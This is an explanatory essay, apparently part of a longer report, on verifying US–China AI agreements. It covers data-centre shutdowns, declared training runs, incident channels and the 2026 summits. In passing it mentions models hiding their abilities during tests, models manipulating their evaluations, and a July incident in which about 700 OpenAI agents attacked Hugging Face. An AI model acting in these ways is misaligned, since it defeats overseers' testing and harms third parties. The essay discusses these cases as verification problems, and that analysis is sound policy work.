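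If the chance of a deal is that low, the steps towards it should be useful on their own. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation. He suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The United States would then invite China to do the same.

Kokotajlo expects China to gain little ground in the meantime, because much of its progress comes from copying American companies and it would slow down with them. This is more optimistic than MIRI's estimate that a US pause would gain only six months, though American companies would still be advancing under Kokotajlo's rule. He describes the idea as tentative. It depends on how much Chinese laboratories could discover on their own if there were less to copy.

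### Closing the data centres first

Governments may decide that they need an agreement before they have the equipment to verify one. Kokotajlo proposes starting with the data centres switched off. Inspectors would visit every declared site and touch the chips to check that they were cold, which requires no new technology. He estimates that a crash programme would then take six to 18 months to get new, transparent data centres working. Existing centres could reopen as engineers fitted them with equipment to prevent large training runs.

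The MIRI draft also lets inspectors confirm that chips are switched off when they can't be used safely. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features inside chips to take two to five years to develop, so the draft relies on physical access until then.

The designs differ in how much delay they can tolerate in detecting and responding to violations once the agreement is running. The MIRI draft keeps the number of operations capped and, if its research ban works, keeps methods from improving. A violator starts far behind and needs a long time to break out, so inspectors can be fairly slow. Under Plan A, breakout gets faster as chips accumulate, so detection and response both have to be nearly immediate. Plan A can begin with a crude check on idle machines, but it cannot safely let training resume until the better checks work.

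Closing the data centres would be very expensive. Suppose a centre has $10 billion of equipment that lasts five years. Closing it for six to 18 months would waste $1 billion to $3 billion of the equipment's useful life, not counting customers' losses. On the AI Futures Project's figures, building verification equipment into a new centre of that price would cost between $10 million and $100 million. This is a strong reason to install verification equipment before there is a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests requiring it in new data centres now, so that after a few years most centres could be inspected without closing.

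A shutdown also has drawbacks for safety. Inspectors can check that declared chips are off, but hidden ones would keep running. The *Executive summary* warns that the risk of somebody secretly developing superintelligence grows with the length of the pause. Safety researchers would lose their computers along with everyone else. People could also keep inventing better training methods on paper, which would create a software overhang. The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent this, but it is the part inspectors are least able to check.

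Businesses and hospitals that depend on AI would press governments to reopen the data centres early. Officials might then accept an inadequate check to avoid another month without the service. A violator could also use the closure to prepare, as the Soviet Union did during the nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

Whether it makes sense to close data centres first depends largely on how long the monitoring equipment would take to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates six to 18 months, while *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates a few years even with serious effort. Governments that feared an imminent intelligence explosion might accept a year's closure. A three-year closure would waste three fifths of the life of the data-centre equipment in the example, and few governments could keep it up. If the longer estimate is right, they would have to reopen some data centres with inspectors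 living on site and only part of the monitoring in place. They would start with those whose chips have connections too slow for large-scale training.

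## The US–China talks of 2026

Both treaty designs assume that the United States and China are willing to negotiate limits on AI. In 2026 the two governments resumed official talks on AI after a two-year gap, and their leaders met three times. They agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They announced no limit on AI development, so there is little yet to verify.

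### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article from Tsinghua University. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that one American aim was to agree on practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

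Relations then got worse. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation (training one model on another's output). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the charge groundless. Twelve days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that Bessent also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held this first dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

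The two governments put both ideas in writing during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. A White House fact sheet promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had recommended a joint statement by the two presidents, but each government published its own text. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the Chinese text as a page long and light on details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other.

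On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The summit on 19 November produced vaguer promises. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military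 AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

| Summit | What the leaders agreed | Form | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start a dialogue on AI | Formal outcome for Beijing, with no American counterpart at first | Whether officials meet |
| Washington, September | A further round of dialogue by November, and an incident channel | A written statement from each government | Whether officials meet and answer messages, but not whether they report every incident |
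| Shenzhen, November | Guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | Press reports of the talks, and Bessent's remarks to CNBC | Nothing so far |

### Turning promises into claims

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. They argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, and examine how to turn a general aim into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, involving public authorities and companies.

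Existing methods fit these names fairly well. METR's staff inside Anthropic carry out a kind of oversight, zero-knowledge proofs are clearly proof-based verification, and network taps and chip features are part of the infrastructure.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices shows why an agreement might need all three. The governments could go further and promise that their companies would test every advanced model before release. A checkable version of that promise would state that the model with a given hash took a given test before a given date and scored below a given level. An evaluator in the room could confirm that the company ran the agreed test. A cryptographic proof could show that the answers came from the model with that hash. Monitoring at the data centre could show that the company was now serving the same model to the public. None of the three would show whether the model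 had concealed its abilities during the test.

Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, another article from Tsinghua, also favours evidence that nobody has to take on trust. Dong wants systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and points out that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights. For large models, though, such proofs are so far practical only for samples.

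The promises of 2026 could become claims like these:

| Promise | A claim someone could check | How | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue | Named officials met by the agreed date | No special method needed | Whether they discussed anything important |
| Run an incident channel | The other side answers a test message within two hours | Regular drills | Whether it reports all its serious incidents |
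| Exchange testing practices | A given model took an agreed test before release | Evaluators, proofs and data-centre monitoring | Whether the model hid its abilities |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | A named officer approved each strike | Records from the weapon systems | Whether the officer exercised any judgment |
| Agree on guardrails | None until the governments define them | – | Everything |

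The military promise would be the hardest to check. Sharing records of approved strikes would reveal what an army attacks and how quickly it decides, and a software update could remove the officer's approval after the inspectors had left. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political difficulties. The promise may still have some value if neither government wants a machine to start a war. But an army that thought its enemy had dropped human approval to make its weapons faster would be tempted to do the same.

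### Declaring large training runs

A more useful agreement could still leave both countries free to develop AI. Daley's article on arms control and AI examines one in which the United States and China could carry out training runs above a set amount of computation only if they declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Each country would then have warning of what the other was about to build. Daley presents this as a test case rather than a finished plan.

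National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the penalties would be. These could start with closer inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Other countries that host the chips would also have to cooperate.

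Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and each side must declare a run 30 days before it starts. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, needs about 29 days to do 10^26 operations. The rival would hear of the run about 59 days before the developer could finish it. Satellites and power readings alone might never show that the site was training a model.

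Such a deal can also work with weaker verification than a ban. A state that breaks a ban gains a model it could not lawfully have, whereas a state that breaks a duty to declare gains only surprise, because it could have trained the same model openly. This lowers G, the gain from cheating in the deterrence condition. If G falls from 10 to 2 while the penalty C stays at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67 to 29 percent.

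A state could try to evade the duty by splitting a training run among several companies or countries so that each part stayed below the threshold. Better algorithms would also let it train more capable models without reaching the threshold, and a reasoning model can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when it answers. Daley therefore treats training compute as a good warning sign for now, but not a permanent one.

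Undeclared sites are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, gives the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips as the size of a detectable site. It cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis, which does not show how small a detectable site could be. But a site with 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach the threshold in the example, so with a high threshold, intelligence agencies would have a fair amount of time to find it.

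The deal helps a laggard more than a leader, because a warning gives the laggard time to speed up or to prepare theft or sabotage. A leader that expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly would give up some of that advantage by joining, and Daley sees no reason for it to do so. The deal makes sense only if both sides expect the competition to continue, neither expects a small lead to settle it, and the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

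A leader may be overconfident. It may also fear losing control of its own AI more than losing the race, and Roussel and colleagues' model includes cases in which the leader pauses while the laggard continues. Daley's objection is strongest when the leader thinks it can build superintelligence both first and safely.

### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

Daley's central claim is that improving one part of verification can worsen another. Daley uses Coe and Vaynman's two limits, the least access that would deter cheating and the most that would be safe to give. Suppose access is measured from 0 to 10, inspectors need at least 4, and anything above 6 would reveal too much. The parties can settle anywhere from 4 to 6. Then AI gets better at analysing records. Inspectors now need only 3, but they can infer so much from each record that anything above 2 is dangerous. No level of access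 meets both limits, so a deal is no longer possible.

That outcome is not inevitable. If the upper limit had fallen only to 5, the range would have been as wide as before. But the inspected state has good reason to worry about the upper limit. Even summary reports, collected over months, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The other side can also keep the data and analyse them again with better AI in five years, so the inspected state has to guess what tools will exist by then.

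Domestic politics can make matters worse. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that instruments can measure the remaining risk, but people must decide how much is acceptable. If a state restricts access because it fears spying, the other side cannot be fully sure it is complying. Opponents of the deal there can cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, as American opponents of a test ban did with the theory that bombs could be tested secretly in caves. Stricter checks require more access, which revives the fear of spying.

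Daley has two suggestions for slowing this cycle. The first is to design monitoring so that information about whether a side is complying can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state. The second is to test alleged ways of cheating under assumptions both sides agreed on beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. Opponents could still call a small risk unacceptable, but they would find it harder to exaggerate the risk.

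### Is verification the obstacle?

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that the political prospects of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, so work on verification now can make more ambitious agreements possible later. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US vice-president JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his remark as a reason to develop verification.

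Daley replies that verification cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The two positions are compatible because they assume different preferences. If each side would prefer to stop as long as the other did too, as in a stag hunt, better verification may be all they need, but it will not persuade a side that would rather win than have both stop.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the terms of the deal are the problem, because China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both sides.

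Their premise is plausible, and how much it matters depends on the type of limit. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries halve their speed. China then needs 18 months to reach the point where the United States is now, so the slowdown doubles its delay. A fixed ceiling narrows the gap, because the United States has to wait there while China catches up. Beijing should therefore prefer a ceiling, and an American government that cares most about its lead should prefer equal cuts in speed, both for reasons that have little to do with verification.

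The proposed threat is more doubtful. The obvious way to hold back Chinese AI is to restrict exports of advanced chips. The United States has done this for years, though smugglers have got many chips through. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened the restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still announced no limit on AI. This is only weak evidence against the threat, since Washington may not have offered to lift the restrictions in return for a limit. But a threat gives leverage only if the other side believes that complying will end the pressure. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would weaken the threat over time.

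Wagman (2026) is more hopeful in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose early warning signs, and slow or stop specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more of AI research, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual growth in computing, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying.

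This is the deterrence condition in words. Such a pact does not require trust, but it does require access. Of Wagman's five signs, only growth in computing is reasonably visible from outside. METR needed employee-like access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a Chinese inspector would get much less. A pact without trust could begin by monitoring computing, but checking the other signs would require better tools or reliance on each side's own reports.

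The events of 2026 suggest that lack of will has been a more immediate obstacle than verification. No proposed limit is publicly known to have failed because the other side refused inspections. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, much as Daley would expect of a confident leader. Beijing objected to measures that might stop it from catching up, which supports Goldstein and Salib's premise.

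The September statements also show that both governments can make precise promises. According to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Coal is easier to count than AI research and involves fewer secrets, but the governments could at least have said which AI incidents they would report and how soon.

Verification may still be important. Officials may not be proposing limits because they expect them to be impossible to check, and the public record wouldn't show this. If governments did agree on a limit today, they would also soon run into the technical problems of verifying it. There may be obstacles besides a lack of political will or tools. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. If both governments spent more on verification research, that would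 be evidence that they want an agreement and are held back by doubts about verification. If good tools existed and the governments still avoided talking about limits, that would support Daley's view.

### Before verification is ready

Either government could start giving warnings without a treaty. It could announce large training runs at sites that satellites can already see, which would reveal little. The other side could compare the announcements with what it knew about construction and power use. A few accurate announcements would make later declarations more believable, though they would not prove that there were no secret runs. If the other side never made similar announcements, the first government could stop.

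Incident reporting is closer to existing policy. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that reporting through the new channel be voluntary and limited to technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would use other channels to deal with each other's hostile acts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that such a system needs only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

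Even reports that nobody can verify carry some information. Suppose a cyberattack comes from one country's data centres, and analysts in the other country think there is a 30 percent chance that it was deliberate. Suppose that a government would promptly report 90 percent of accidents, and would pass off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A prompt report of an accident then lowers the chance of a deliberate attack to 19 percent, while silence raises it to 68 percent.

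A channel that fails in a crisis can do harm, because an honest call that does not get through looks the same as no call. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The recommendations therefore include regular exchanges outside emergencies. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren similarly conclude from the two countries' military maritime talks that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

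Governments also need to hear from companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out the private sector. In the Hugging Face incident in July, Washington could not have told Beijing what had happened until OpenAI realised that the roughly 700 attacking agents were its own.

Joint research on verification tools takes longer, so starting early matters more. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an example of rivals doing such work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The two countries could also work towards a data centre that both have inspected and can use for confidential checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes such a data centre in one of its schemes.

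Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international group of seismologists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the comprehensive test ban. AI researchers do not have that long, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones, and would measure what each tool detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning.

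Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises keeping such technical exchanges separate from negotiations and putting off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The separation would protect the experts' work from disputes over tariffs and chips. But putting off red lines could delay any limit until AI had made it much harder to enforce, so the governments should at least discuss in the meantime what a limit would cover.

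Each country can also take steps at home, which Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel". Washington and Beijing could each require testing before release, or a short wait before companies use a new model for AI research. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a complete one-month halt by American companies would shorten it by at most a sixth, and they could resume work if China did nothing.

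Other steps are much harder to reverse than pausing a training run. A company cannot take back a training method it has published or weights it has released, and a government that has dismantled its chips would need years to replace them. These concessions should wait until the other side's part of the bargain can be checked.
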